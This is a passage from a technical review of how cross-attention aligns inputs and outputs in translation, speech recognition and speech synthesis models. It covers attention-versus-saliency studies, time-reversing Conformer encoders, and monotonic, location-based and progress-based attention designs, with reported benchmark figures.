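Translation is a harder test because the correct path through the source sentence can move backwards. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of recurrent models with word alignments from a conventional tool and found that the two could be shifted relative to each other. They suggested that one good reason for a mismatch is that a verb's translation may depend on its subject and object, so the decoder has reason to attend to all three words, while a word alignment links only the verbs. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, also attributed the difference to context words that influence the translation, and found that closer agreement with word alignments does not always help the model predict the next word.

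In Transformers, part of the displacement has a simpler cause. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that the decoder computes its attention before it has chosen the next word. When it is about to write "champ", its latest input is "le", and in the lower layers its state may represent "le" better than "champ", so the weights may fall on "the". One step later, "champ" is the input and the weights may fall on "field", but that row of the matrix belongs to the next word, "vert". When this happens, reading each row as the alignment of the word being written links that word to the source of the previous word. The correct alignment is one row further down.

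Transformers also put weight on tokens that correspond to nothing in the output. *On The Alignment Problem In Multi-Head Attention-Based Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives an example in which a user wants a particular Chinese word translated as "powerful" instead of "strong". The system uses the largest attention weight to find the English word that came from the Chinese one. In an ordinary Transformer, that weight pointed to the end of the sentence, so the replacement failed.

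Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that such errors are systematic. The weights on uninformative source tokens regulate how much the prediction depends on the source and how much on the words already generated. The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when nothing in the source is relevant to the next word. The head can then put most of its weight on a token with a short value vector, which adds little to the context. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a full stop with a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on "field" with a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention aligns words badly but largely explains the model's predictions.

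The information needed for a good alignment may still be in the network. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) adds an attention layer that predicts the next word from the encoder's information alone, so it cannot use the words already written. After training, the method takes the correct target word and adjusts the attention weights by gradient descent to make that word more probable. On two public datasets, the adjusted weights aligned words about as well as Giza++, a long-established statistical tool, and far better than the Transformer's ordinary attention weights. This works for aligning a finished translation, but not during translation, when the next word is not yet known.

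### When a state describes another part of the input

Even when all the attention weight is on one position, it identifies only the encoder state there, and that state may not describe the input at that position. Each encoder layer can bring in information from other positions, which is known as context mixing. For example, the recurrent eSCAN network produced the second RUN for "run twice" while attending to "twice".

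Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues describe a much more extreme case in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension* (2024). They trained speech recognisers with a Conformer encoder, which combines self-attention with convolutions, and a recurrent decoder with a single cross-attention head. In 12 of 13 training runs with different random starting values, the attention moved backwards, from the end of the recording to the beginning. The transcripts were still in the right order because the encoder had reversed the sequence, so its last vectors described the first words. In two of the runs, the encoder had also shuffled some segments.

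Schmitt and colleagues traced how this comes about:

1. Early in training, the decoder attends only to the first few encoder positions. These are probably easy to recognise because of silence and padding.
2. The encoder's self-attention learns to collect information from the whole recording at those positions.
3. The decoder then starts to use another position, which happens to lie near the end, and the encoder moves the sound of the first word there.
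4. For the next word, the easiest position to find is a neighbouring one. Most of the free positions lie before it, and the order grows backwards.

The reversal happens in one of the encoder's twelve blocks, where the output of self-attention has a norm of about 60, compared with 23 for the information that bypasses it. The normalisation that follows removes almost all of the original order. The Aligner-Encoders of Stooke and colleagues also move their information within a single layer, but their training requires it. The training objective for Schmitt and colleagues' models did not require a reversal, and the reversal did some harm. The best reversed model had a word error rate of 6.6% on the harder LibriSpeech test set, compared with 5.8% for the model that kept the normal order.

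Timestamps read from the attention of a reversed model would place the first word at the end of the recording. Schmitt and colleagues recovered the correct times using gradients instead. For each output token, they calculated how strongly a small change in each frame at the encoder's input would change the token's probability. This gradient passes through the whole encoder, so it accounts for any rearrangement. They then searched for the best forward path, much as Yeh and colleagues did. Word boundaries were off by an average of 72 milliseconds in a reversed model and 56 milliseconds in a normal one. In earlier work, a well-tuned CTC model trained on phonemes had reached 38 milliseconds, although under slightly different conditions.

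In the experiments, adding a CTC loss to the encoder reliably prevented the reversal, and so did disabling self-attention for the first pass through the training data. Many speech recognisers already use a CTC loss, which may be why nobody had reported the problem before. Whisper's attention heads can align accurately only because its encoder leaves most information near its original position.

### Comparing attention with what the input does

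Testing the second claim, that attention shows what the decoder relied on, requires an independent measure of reliance. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used saliency maps in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*. They hid random parts of a recording's spectrogram, which shows the energy at each time and frequency, and measured how much the model's prediction for each token changed. They repeated this 20,000 times for each map. A part is salient if hiding it tends to change the prediction a lot. They made a second set of maps by blanking encoder states instead of parts of the spectrogram.

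The table shows how closely attention, averaged over all heads and layers, correlates with each kind of map for one of their models, which both transcribes and translates English and Italian. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Task | With the input | With the encoder output |
|---|---|---|
| English transcription | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Italian transcription | 0.54 | 0.59 |
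| English into Italian | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Italian into English | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Attention agrees better with the encoder output than with the input in every row. Context mixing should produce this difference, because only the input maps depend on what the encoder does. But the agreement is far from complete even at the encoder output, where attention operates directly.

Papi and colleagues report that cross-attention captures about 50% of the input's relevance and at best 52% to 75% of the encoder output's. These percentages are correlation coefficients, so reading them as shares of variance overstates how much attention captures. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is 25% for a coefficient of 0.5 and 56% for one of 0.75.

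Another of their tests is more favorable to it. They removed the frames that a map rated most important, 5% at a time, and measured how quickly the transcript got worse. A better map makes the transcript worsen faster, which gives it a higher score.

| Map | Score |
|---|---|
| Saliency by time and frequency | 91.3 |
| Saliency by time only | 52.9 |
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |

Most of the gap between attention and the full saliency map exists because attention weights cannot represent frequency. The gap is much smaller when the map, like attention, has only a time axis.

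Context mixing may also have a larger effect in general than in these models, because Papi and colleagues trained them with a CTC loss on the encoder output. In the other study, this loss stopped encoders from reversing the audio.

These results are compatible with those from Whisper because the two studies compare attention with different things. A model may recognise a word partly from the sounds around it, and a saliency map should then include those sounds, but a timestamp should not. This could also explain why the studies recommend different ways of combining heads. In Papi and colleagues' English recogniser, no single head's correlation with the input saliency maps exceeded 0.52, but the average of the eight heads in the last layer reached 0.59. If heads collect different pieces of evidence, their average shows more of what the decoder uses. In Whisper, including all the heads made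 it harder to find word boundaries. Papi and colleagues suggest that averaging over heads and layers may make timestamps more robust. That fits the finding that Whisper's fixed set of heads did worse than the upper half of the decoder, but filtering did better than either.

Speed is the main argument for using attention despite these gaps. For the smallest of the three models, transcribing the test set took about two and a half minutes and also produced the attention weights. Calculating the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

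### The dispute over explanation

Researchers had already argued over the second claim for text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words, and found only weak correlations. They also shuffled the attention weights in trained models, and searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found very different weights that did this. They reasoned that if two very different sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

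Such alternatives are unsurprising because the context vector is a weighted sum of encoder states. Moving weight between identical states, as with repeated words, leaves the context vector unchanged. States in a recurrent encoder share much of their information, so moving weight between them can have little effect even if the words differ.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the search finds alternative weights separately for each example. A trained model must produce suitable weights for every input with one set of parameters, and the search does not show that any such model would produce the alternatives. They also propose testing the learned weights more directly by using them in a simple diagnostic network to see whether they contain useful information.

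Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace show that a set of weights need not be the only one compatible with a prediction. Under Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, the weights may still describe how this particular model reached that prediction. This weaker standard, which doesn't require the weights to be unique, may be enough for an alignment. For example, when the decoder copies a name that occurs twice, either occurrence is an acceptable source.

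### Imposing attributions on a model

If a map of input relevance describes how one model translates, giving that map to another model should help it translate. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* with eight kinds of map, including attention weights, gradients and the effect of blanking single tokens. They extracted the maps from a trained translation model, then trained new Transformers, combining the maps with the attention scores in either the encoder's self-attention or cross-attention.

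These are the BLEU scores for German-to-English translation with maps made from the first model's attention. The new model scored 25.8 without any map.

| How the map enters the scores | In the encoder | In cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 40.5 | 16.9 |
| Averaged | 37.3 | 20.0 |
| Multiplied | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Replaces the scores | 40.2 | 15.7 |

The maps usually made translations worse when used in cross-attention, where an alignment should help most. The largest gain for any method was 4.7 points, for a gradient-based map in French–English translation. In Arabic-to-English translation, replacing the scores with the first model's attention reduced BLEU from 40.7 to 13.7.

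Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map stops matching the text, because each map belongs to a fixed translation. Once the new model writes a different word or adds one, it still attends as if it had followed that translation, which makes it hard to recover. Fixed cross-attention has the same weakness when an extra word shifts the rest of a sentence.

The way the maps enter the model must also account for some of the damage. Their values lie between 0 and 1 and are applied before the softmax, so when a map replaces the scores, the gap between the highest and lowest score is at most 1. By the exp(δ)/n limit on attention weights, no word in a 30-word sentence can get a weight above about 0.09, even if the map identifies the right word. The failure of replacement is therefore weak evidence about whether the maps were correct. But adding a map leaves the model's own scores intact, so the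 drop to 16.9 fits the mismatch explanation better.

The large gains in the encoder do not prove that the maps are good alignments either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the maps from the correct translations and supplied them during testing, so a map can reveal part of the answer. They treat the scores as a way to compare methods, not as ordinary translation results. Maps from attention and from blanking tokens usually helped most, which suggests that attention contains useful information about how source and target are linked. But the experiment cannot show that cross-attention would benefit from an accurate alignment supplied at each output step. Hupkes and colleagues did supply the correct weights at every step in their lookup-table task, and their networks became almost perfect.

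### Changing the encoder states

Another way to find out what the decoder takes from a position is to change the encoder state there. Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues did this with speech synthesisers in *SpeechSplice* (2026). They encoded two sentences that differed only in one name, then replaced the states for the name in the first sentence with those for the name in the second. The decoder then generated speech for the first sentence from the altered states.

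Native listeners compared the altered speech with the unaltered speech and chose which one contained the second name. They picked the altered speech in 99.4% of judgments for English, 98.6% for Japanese and 100% for Chinese. Automatic transcripts indicate that the rest of the sentence stayed almost the same.

Attention weights could not have shown this, because a high weight on a name's position does not establish that the state there still describes the name or that the decoder uses it. The replacement showed both for pronunciation. It also limits how much context mixing can have mattered. The neighbouring states still came from the sentence with the original name, so if they had contained enough information about its sound, listeners should have heard the old name or a blend of the two names.

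Kurihara and colleagues then blocked cross-attention to the positions of the name. The altered and unaltered versions became practically identical, and they conclude that cross-attention to these positions carries the effect. This result was almost guaranteed in this architecture, because the decoder reads the encoder's output only through cross-attention and the two versions differed only at the blocked positions. The test confirms that the intervention worked and that the effect has no other route to the decoder.

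Without any replacement of encoder states, blocking encoder positions raised the phoneme error rate in the generated speech from 57% to 89%. This was measured on Japanese words with one written form and two readings, against the intended reading. The remaining encoder states evidently could not make up for the missing ones. When those positions were available, replacing their states lowered the error rate from 57% to 42%. A similar test in English found no detectable improvement from the replacement, so its success depends on the words and on how the researchers measure it.

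The method works less well in synthesisers that process text and speech as one sequence. When Kurihara and colleagues replaced the states near the end of the network, the pronunciation moved towards the target in 3% to 27% of cases across five such systems, compared with 42% to 65% across five systems with cross-attention. In the single-sequence systems, the speech tokens attend to the text in every layer, so most layers had already used the original word. Replacing the states in an earlier layer helped in four of these five systems. In an encoder-decoder, the decoder uses a single set of encoder states, which makes the results of this kind of test much easier to interpret.

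### Heads that point correctly when the answer is wrong

Researchers can also change the input and see whether the attention changes with it. Woo, Jeong and Chung (2026), in *When Sounds Turn Heads*, asked audio language models when a particular sound, such as a skidding car, occurs in a recording. These models use self-attention instead of cross-attention, but the same question applies to their weights. For each model, the researchers selected eight heads whose attention changed with the sound named in the question. When they moved a sound to another part of the recording, these heads' attention moved with it.

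The heads also influenced the answers. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the accuracy of the models' timestamps more than removing random heads did in 10 of 11 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in seven. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that some heads become active only when researchers disable others, so a small effect in such a test does not prove that a head normally does little. It also notes that researchers have hardly studied removing cross-attention heads.

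The attention was often more accurate than the answer. On a set of household recordings, Woo and colleagues counted how often the selected heads located the sound well but the model's stated time missed it almost completely. Depending on the model, this happened in 16% to 35% of the cases where a sound was present and the model gave a time. It also happened with random heads in 10% to 20% of cases, so only part of the figure is specific to the selected heads. Still, the weights can follow the input correctly and influence the answer without determining it, so a correct alignment does not rule out an error in later steps.

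### Timestamps and simultaneous translation

For timestamps, the user needs to know where a word occurs in the original audio, not why the decoder chose it. Selected heads work well for this if the encoder keeps its information in place and the transcript follows the speech. The required precision also matters. Whisper's filtered heads had an F1 of 94.7 on TIMIT with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds. On recorded meetings, they had an F1 of 77.4 with the same tolerance and 61.9 with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds.

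Some simultaneous translation systems, like the one Parcollet and colleagues tested, wait for more input when their attention falls near the end of what they have received. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) applies this rule to a language model without separate cross-attention. The table shows how well the model's attention matched known word alignments, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| English into | Eight selected heads | All 336 heads |
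|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4 | 68.5 |
| Chinese | 93.5 | 65.8 |
| Italian | 91.9 | 67.4 |

As in Whisper, a few heads contain most of the usable alignment. Here, a fixed selection of heads also worked on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

In this application, misreading the attention weights can make the system write at the wrong time. If a head attends to the last token because no source information is needed, the system will wait for input it does not need. If the encoder has moved information from the end of the input to earlier positions, the system may write too early.

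## Which changes make the alignment reliable, and what do they cost?

A speech synthesiser reads its text from beginning to end, so the next sound almost always comes from the current position or the one after it. Content-based attention doesn't use this order and searches the whole text at every step. In *Location-Relative Attention Mechanisms for Robust Long-Form Speech Synthesis*, Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2019) tested attention that cannot compare content at all.

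They used Tacotron, a recurrent encoder-decoder that converts phonemes into a spectrogram, and changed only its attention. The original Tacotron has content-based attention, and its successor has the location-aware attention of Chorowski and colleagues. They compared both kinds of attention with two mechanisms that set the weights without using the encoder states.

### Attention without content

Gaussian-mixture attention builds on the sliding window that Graves used for handwriting. It places five bell curves over the text, and a position's weight is the combined height of the curves there. At each step, a small network uses the decoder state to compute each curve's width, its share of the mixture and the distance Δ that its centre moves.

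Graves computed Δ with an exponential. The version that worked best here uses the softplus function, log(1 + exp(x)), which is also positive everywhere but grows much more slowly. Training starts with Δ near 1 and a standard deviation near 10, so the curves move forwards from the first step and cover a fairly long stretch of text.

As in Graves's network, the weights need not sum to 1. With a single curve whose standard deviation is 0.3 positions, they sum to 1.34 when the curve's centre lies exactly on a phoneme and 0.66 when it lies halfway between two. The context vector therefore grows and shrinks as the curve moves. Battenberg and colleagues report occasional spikes and dropouts of this kind, and forcing the weights to sum to 1 made training unstable. The attention can also drift backwards if a curve widens or if the decoder gives more weight to one that lags behind.

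Their other mechanism, dynamic convolution attention, avoids both problems. It starts from location-aware attention and removes the terms that compare the decoder state with the encoder states:

a_st = vᵀ tanh(G f_st + D g_st + b) + log u_st

All three remaining inputs are computed from the previous step's attention weights. Learned filters that stay the same at every step produce the vector f_st. On their own, these filters would move the attention at one fixed speed. The network computes the filters for g_st from the decoder state at each step, so the decoder can speed up or slow down the attention.

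The last term is a fixed filter that limits movement. If the previous step put all its weight on position 40, the filter gives 0.74 to position 40, divides the other 0.26 among positions 41 to 50, and gives nothing to the rest, so the average move is one position forward. The logarithm turns each zero into a very large negative score, so the attention cannot move backward or jump more than ten positions ahead. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

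### Learning speed, naturalness and long texts

Battenberg and colleagues trained eight variants ten times each, for 10,000 steps, on two sets of audiobook recordings. Utterances lasted at most 5 seconds in the Lessac set and 10 seconds in the LJ set. They could tell when a model had aligned because its spectrograms suddenly became much more like the real ones.

On the shorter recordings, the best Gaussian version and dynamic convolution aligned fastest and never failed. Content-based and location-aware attention also aligned in every run, while the other Gaussian versions often failed or aligned late. On the longer recordings, content-based attention had trouble aligning within 10,000 steps. The best Gaussian version and dynamic convolution each failed once in ten runs, while location-aware attention was slower but never failed. Removing content therefore speeds up learning but doesn't guarantee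 it. The team considers a failed run a minor problem, because it shows early and one can restart the training. They also noticed that slow alignment sometimes leaves a worse model, probably because the rest of the network trains longer on the wrong context.

Listeners then rated the naturalness of ordinary sentences from 1 to 5.

| Attention | Lessac | LJ |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based | 4.07 | 4.19 |
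| Location-aware | 4.31 | 4.34 |
| Gaussian mixture | 4.32 | 4.29 |
| Dynamic convolution | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| Human recording | 4.64 | 4.55 |

The scores in the middle three rows are equal within their margins of error, which are up to 0.08. Content-based attention scored lower because it occasionally failed completely. For sentences like those in training, listeners could hear no benefit from comparing content.

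The differences were much larger on 1,034 passages of 10 to 299 words from the Harry Potter novels. A speech recogniser transcribed the generated speech, and the team counted the wrong characters. Errors rose sharply with content-based attention once a passage took longer to say than the longest training recording, and with location-aware attention at about three times that length. Gaussian-mixture and dynamic convolution attention showed no such rise at any length tested.

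Neither of these two mechanisms needs to represent an absolute position in the text, because moving forward one phoneme is the same operation at position 1,000 as at position 30. Location-aware attention also uses the previous weights, so its content terms are a plausible reason why it failed sooner. But dynamic convolution also adds a fixed filter, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that filter from the effect of removing the content terms.

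When attention follows bell curves that slide along the input, the decoder can no longer search the input. In Chiu and colleagues' tests on long recordings, this method did far better than ordinary attention but worse than a transducer.

### A position that only moves forwards

Dropping content would waste much of what a Transformer can do, since its heads can each look for something different. Battenberg and colleagues later kept the content comparison in Very Attentive Tacotron, the synthesiser that made no errors in the repeated-words test. It tracks a single number m_s, the current position in the text, and adds a bias to each score that depends on the distance from it:

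a_st = (q_s · k_t) / √d_k + β(m_s − t)

Every head learns its own function β. A small recurrent network moves m_s forwards at each step by an amount that is always positive.

T5's self-attention has such biases, but only for whole-number distances. Training could not learn m_s from them, because moving it slightly would usually leave every bias unchanged. Very Attentive Tacotron instead interpolates between the biases at neighbouring whole-number distances. If a head's bias is −1 at distance 2 and −3 at distance 3, it is −1.5 at distance 2.25, and moving m_s forwards by 0.1 lowers it to −1.7. This changes the attention weights and therefore the loss, so gradient descent can learn the position without alignment labels.

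T5's position biases are the same for all distances beyond a limit, which is 64 encoder positions in Very Attentive Tacotron. The model therefore subtracts 1 from the score for each position past the limit. At distance 74 the penalty is 10, which divides the weight by about 22,000. Early experiments prevented attention to such distant positions by starting training with very narrow windows, but these would have kept the heads from using more distant text. With the penalty, the windows can start wide. After training, some heads put most of their weight on the current position, while others put it on later or earlier positions or spread it as far as the limit.

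The table gives character error rates for two test sets. The T5 baseline is the one from the repeated-words test.

| Speech | Lessac voice | LibriTTS |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Very Attentive Tacotron | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| T5 baseline | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| Tacotron with Gaussian-mixture attention | 3.7% | – |
| Duration-based model | – | 3.3% |

Both Transformers were trained on recordings of at most 9.6 seconds, but some test sentences last up to 20 seconds. In a separate test with texts of up to 1,500 characters, or about 90 seconds of speech, Very Attentive Tacotron showed no loss of accuracy. The baseline's errors rose sharply soon after the speech exceeded the training length, and it left out or repeated whole clauses and sometimes babbled.

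Listeners heard no clear difference in naturalness between the baseline and Very Attentive Tacotron. On a scale from −3 to 3, the baseline scored −0.06 against Very Attentive Tacotron, with a margin of error of 0.14. The older Tacotron scored −0.32, but its attention may not be the cause, because it had trained on a single voice and predicts one fixed spectrogram instead of a range of possibilities. The duration-based model predicts how long each phoneme lasts, so it needs no attention. It made fewer errors than the human speakers because it over-enunciates, and the researchers thought it sounded monotonous and robotic. Listeners' ratings showed no clear difference between it and Very Attentive Tacotron.

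The extra position slows training by 12% to 20%. Each value of m_s depends on the one before, and there are no correct values to supply in advance during training, so the small recurrent network must run one step at a time. The rest of the decoder still handles all steps in parallel. The model has only about 4% more parameters than the baseline, but it takes more effort to build and configure.

Battenberg and colleagues recommend the design for tasks whose alignment is broadly monotonic, such as speech synthesis and recognition. They expect the wide windows to allow for small changes of order, as in "$5", where the dollar sign is written first but spoken last. They tested the design only on English speech synthesis, so how much reordering it can handle remains open.

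### Choosing one position at a time

Raffel, Luong and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, imposed a stricter rule. At each output step, the decoder starts from the position it chose last and moves forwards until it stops. It then receives that single encoder state as its context vector. The probability of stopping at a position comes from its alignment score:

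p_st = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_st))

The decoder can output its first word before the input ends, and it never returns to earlier input positions. For 500 audio frames and 50 output letters, it computes roughly 500 scores, while ordinary attention computes 25,000.

The discrete decision to stop at a position has no useful gradient, so in training the decoder receives the expected context vector. Suppose three positions remain, starting with the one chosen last, and their stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The attention weights are the probabilities that the decoder stops at each position, which are 0.2 for the first, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the second, and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 for the third. The remaining 0.032 is the probability of never stopping, and it is assigned to a vector of zeros.

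After training, the decoder stops at the first position whose probability is above 0.5, in this case position 2. It then receives a single state, whereas during training it received a blend of states. To reduce this mismatch, Raffel and colleagues add random noise to the scores during training, which encourages the network to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The cost was measured by changing only the attention in existing models. With "soft monotonic" attention, the decoder still takes a weighted average over input positions after training, so it cannot run while the input is still arriving.

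| Task | Softmax | Soft monotonic | Hard monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (word error rate, lower is better) | 16.0% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Headlines (ROUGE-1, higher is better) | 38.2 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| English–Vietnamese (BLEU, higher is better) | 23.3 | – | 22.6 to 23.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the drop in performance comes from having to pick a single position. Moving only forwards accounts for 0.5 points of the drop in speech recognition and 0.2 in headline writing, even though headlines often change the order of the words.

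The networks learned to work around the restriction. For "a huge famine", whose words change order in Vietnamese, the decoder produced the whole translation from the encoder state at "famine", which covers the full phrase because the encoder reads from left to right. The headline model, whose encoder reads in both directions, turned "criticism of human rights" into "human rights criticism", and Raffel and colleagues believe the encoder had already rearranged the information. In both cases the attention weights no longer show which input word each output word corresponds to, much as in the reversed Conformer encoders.

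Raffel et al. chose Vietnamese because translating between it and English needs only local reordering. They did not expect the alignment between English and Japanese or Korean to be monotonic, and they tested neither pair. The fixed cross-attention of You et al. did badly on English–Japanese, but it was more restrictive than monotonic attention because the decoder could not choose when to move along the input.

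Nor does forward movement alone protect against long inputs, as most of the forward-only mechanisms in Chiu and colleagues' tests showed.

### Measuring progress instead of position

*VoiceStar* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder-decoder speech synthesiser whose rotary encodings use the fraction of the sequence completed instead of a count of tokens. For a text of T phonemes and an output of S steps, phoneme t gets the position 2,000 · t/T and output step s gets 2,000 · s/S.

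For example, 100 phonemes might take 20 seconds to say, which is 1,000 steps in this model. Phoneme 50 and step 500 are both halfway, so both get position 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 2,000. An untrained network therefore tends to attend to roughly the right part of the text, and it can then use content to correct for pauses and changes of pace. In a text twice as long, the positions are closer together but stay on the same scale, so none exceeds the range seen in training.

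The fraction also indicates how much remains, which Swietojanski and colleagues' absolute encodings did not. A smaller version of VoiceStar missed the intended duration by 1.8 seconds on average with ordinary rotary encodings, but by 0.009 seconds with progress encodings, which is as close as its 0.02-second steps allow.

Peng and colleagues trained these smaller models on at most 20 seconds of speech, including the sample of the voice to imitate, and tested them on 20 to 30 seconds. Progress encodings reduced the word error rate from 11.5% to 6.8%. They had to be used in both the encoder and the decoder, since using them only in the decoder raised the rate to 28.7%. At lengths seen in training, they made little difference (8.5% against 8.8%). Improving the training examples helped more at those lengths, where taking some voice samples from a different recording by the same speaker and varying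 their speed reduced the rate from 8.5% to 5.7%.

The full model was trained on utterances of up to 30 seconds. The table compares its word error rates with those of two systems that generate all parts of an utterance in parallel.

| Total length | VoiceStar | MaskGCT | F5-TTS | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 seconds | 3.5% | 3.9% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 30–40 seconds | 7.3% | 13.8% | 34.2% | 3.1% |
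| 40–50 seconds | 11.9% | 82.3% | 52.4% | 2.5% |

VoiceStar degrades far more slowly than the others, but its error rate still more than triples, possibly because neighbouring phonemes lie closer together on the scale than they ever did in training. Very Attentive Tacotron avoids this problem because the distance between neighbouring phonemes is the same in a text of any length. The two systems were trained on different data and tested differently, though, so their error rates are not comparable.

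The drawback is that someone has to set the duration in advance. Peng and colleagues estimated it from the speaking rate in the voice sample for short texts, but for these long tests they supplied the true duration of the human recording.

### One piece of speech per text token

A synthesiser can also avoid the problem by making the text and audio sequences equally long. In *TADA*, Dang, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce one sound vector per text token, along with the token's timing. A separate decoder expands these vectors into audio. Each step corresponds to one token, so the alignment cannot drift.

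An utterance counted as a hallucination if more than 15% of its characters were wrong. TADA produced no hallucinations, while three large systems that generate speech at a fixed rate produced 17, 24 and 41. TADA was about five to eight times as fast as these systems because it needs only two or three steps per second of speech.

These results support the design but don't prove that it is necessary. IndexTTS2, an autoregressive system without this one-to-one pairing, had a character error rate of 0.31% on one test set, compared with 0.73% for the smaller TADA model. Dang and colleagues point out that IndexTTS2 was trained on less but cleaner speech. TADA also scored lower than most of its competitors on an automatic measure of audio quality, and its voice sometimes drifted during long passages. TADA still needs an alignment, since a separate CTC model has to locate every text token in the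 training recordings and in each voice sample.

### Better alignment through training

Decoder-only synthesisers have no cross-attention, but a few of their self-attention heads align the text with the speech instead. *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) used these heads to train CosyVoice2 without alignment labels.

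A head's score is the share of its attention to the text that lies on the best path, which is the path through the text that collects the most attention. At each step along a path, a speech token may stay at the current text token or move to the next. Suppose three speech tokens divide their attention between two text tokens as 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.2 and 0.8. The best path stays on the first text token for two steps and then moves to the second. It collects 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.3 out of 3, for a score of 0.77. On 400 difficult sentences, higher scores for the best heads went with fewer errors (correlation 0.64).

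Wang and colleagues then reserved half the heads in two middle layers for the text and added a loss that raises the attention along the best path. This loss has the same form as the supervised loss −log α_r, except that the position r comes from the model's own attention.

Another version trains a second model on alignments extracted from the first. While generating speech, the second model must also predict which text token it is on and what fraction of the text it has completed. The table lists error rates on one of the two test collections.

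| Version of CosyVoice2 | Difficult texts | Ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6% | 1.9% |
| Heads reserved, no new loss | 13.9% | 1.8% |
| With alignment loss | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| Second model, predicts text token | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Second model, also predicts progress | 10.0% | 1.9% |

The training helps with difficult texts, which include repeated phrases and structures, and changes almost nothing on ordinary ones. The gain from predicting progress fits the earlier explanation of repetition errors, since two copies of a phrase have the same words but different progress values. But about three quarters of the original errors on difficult texts remain.

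A loss that relies on the model's own path could also reinforce a wrong alignment. *AlignDPO* gives reason to take this risk seriously. It trained a decoder-only synthesiser on pairs of the synthesiser's own outputs, making the better one in each pair more probable and the worse one less so. The synthesiser generated 20 to 30 candidates for each text, and speech recognisers separated correct speech from speech with skipped, repeated or invented words. An added loss rewarded monotonic attention in the three heads that already aligned text and speech, but only for the better output.

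The table gives the share of utterances in which an automatic detector found wrong content, and the share with at least four wrong content words. The entropy measures how widely these heads spread their attention. It is 0 if all the weight is on one position and 0.69 if it is split equally between two positions.

| Training | Wrong content | Severe cases | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8% | 4.4% | 1.01 |
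| Alignment loss on all training speech | 28.6% | – | 0.08 |
| Preference pairs | 15.0% | 1.4% | 0.84 |
| Preference pairs with alignment loss | 11.3% | 0.6% | 0.48 |

The preference pairs brought most of the improvement, and the alignment loss added to it. When the alignment loss was used on all the training speech without preferences, it made attention extremely sharp but hardly reduced errors. A head can put all its weight on the wrong position. Among models trained with both preference pairs and the alignment loss, those with moderately sharp attention worked best.

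The choice of which outputs receive the alignment loss matters most on difficult texts. Applying the loss only to the better outputs gave a word error rate of 27.0% on a set of long and difficult texts, while applying it to the worse outputs too gave 30.2%. The worse outputs contain skipped and repeated words, so rewarding a tidy alignment for them trains the model to treat faulty outputs as correctly aligned.

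About half of the detector's alarms were false, so the true rates are lower than those in the table. Human checks of 53 utterances per model found the same order, with 24 errors for the original model, 10 for preference pairs alone and 5 for the combination. The study covers only one model and one training corpus, and it doesn't explain why an alignment loss in ordinary training helped CosyVoice2 but not this model. Wang and colleagues had over ten times as much speech and worked in Mandarin, and either difference might matter.

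### Positions in encoder-decoder language models

A general language model's output need not follow the order of its input. The start of an answer may depend on the last sentence of a document, and a later part on the opening paragraph. Recent encoder-decoder language models therefore give cross-attention some information about position and learn the alignment during training.

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses rotary encodings in cross-attention as well as self-attention, and continues the encoder's position numbering in the decoder. After an input of T tokens, output step s has position T + s, so its distance from input token t is T + s − t. If a task needs token s at step s, the correct token is always T positions back. A head could attend at that distance for inputs of one length, but the distance changes with T. The scheme therefore doesn't build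 in the alignment, as VoiceStar's fractions do.

Zhang and colleagues trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models of up to 8 billion parameters to continue ordinary text, where the output doesn't align with particular input positions. The models read 1,024 tokens and predicted the next 1,024. Beyond 4,096 tokens, the decoder-only models abruptly became much worse at predicting the text, while the encoder-decoder models declined gradually. Below that length, the decoder-only models were often better. In the cross-attention, most output tokens attended to the same small subset of the input, which changed little from step to step. The team suspects that this pattern helps the model use distant information but hasn't established that it causes the more gradual decline. The encoder-decoder models were also less stable in training and needed an additional normalisation step.

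These tests used long outputs but inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, so they do not show whether cross-attention can locate the right position in a long document.

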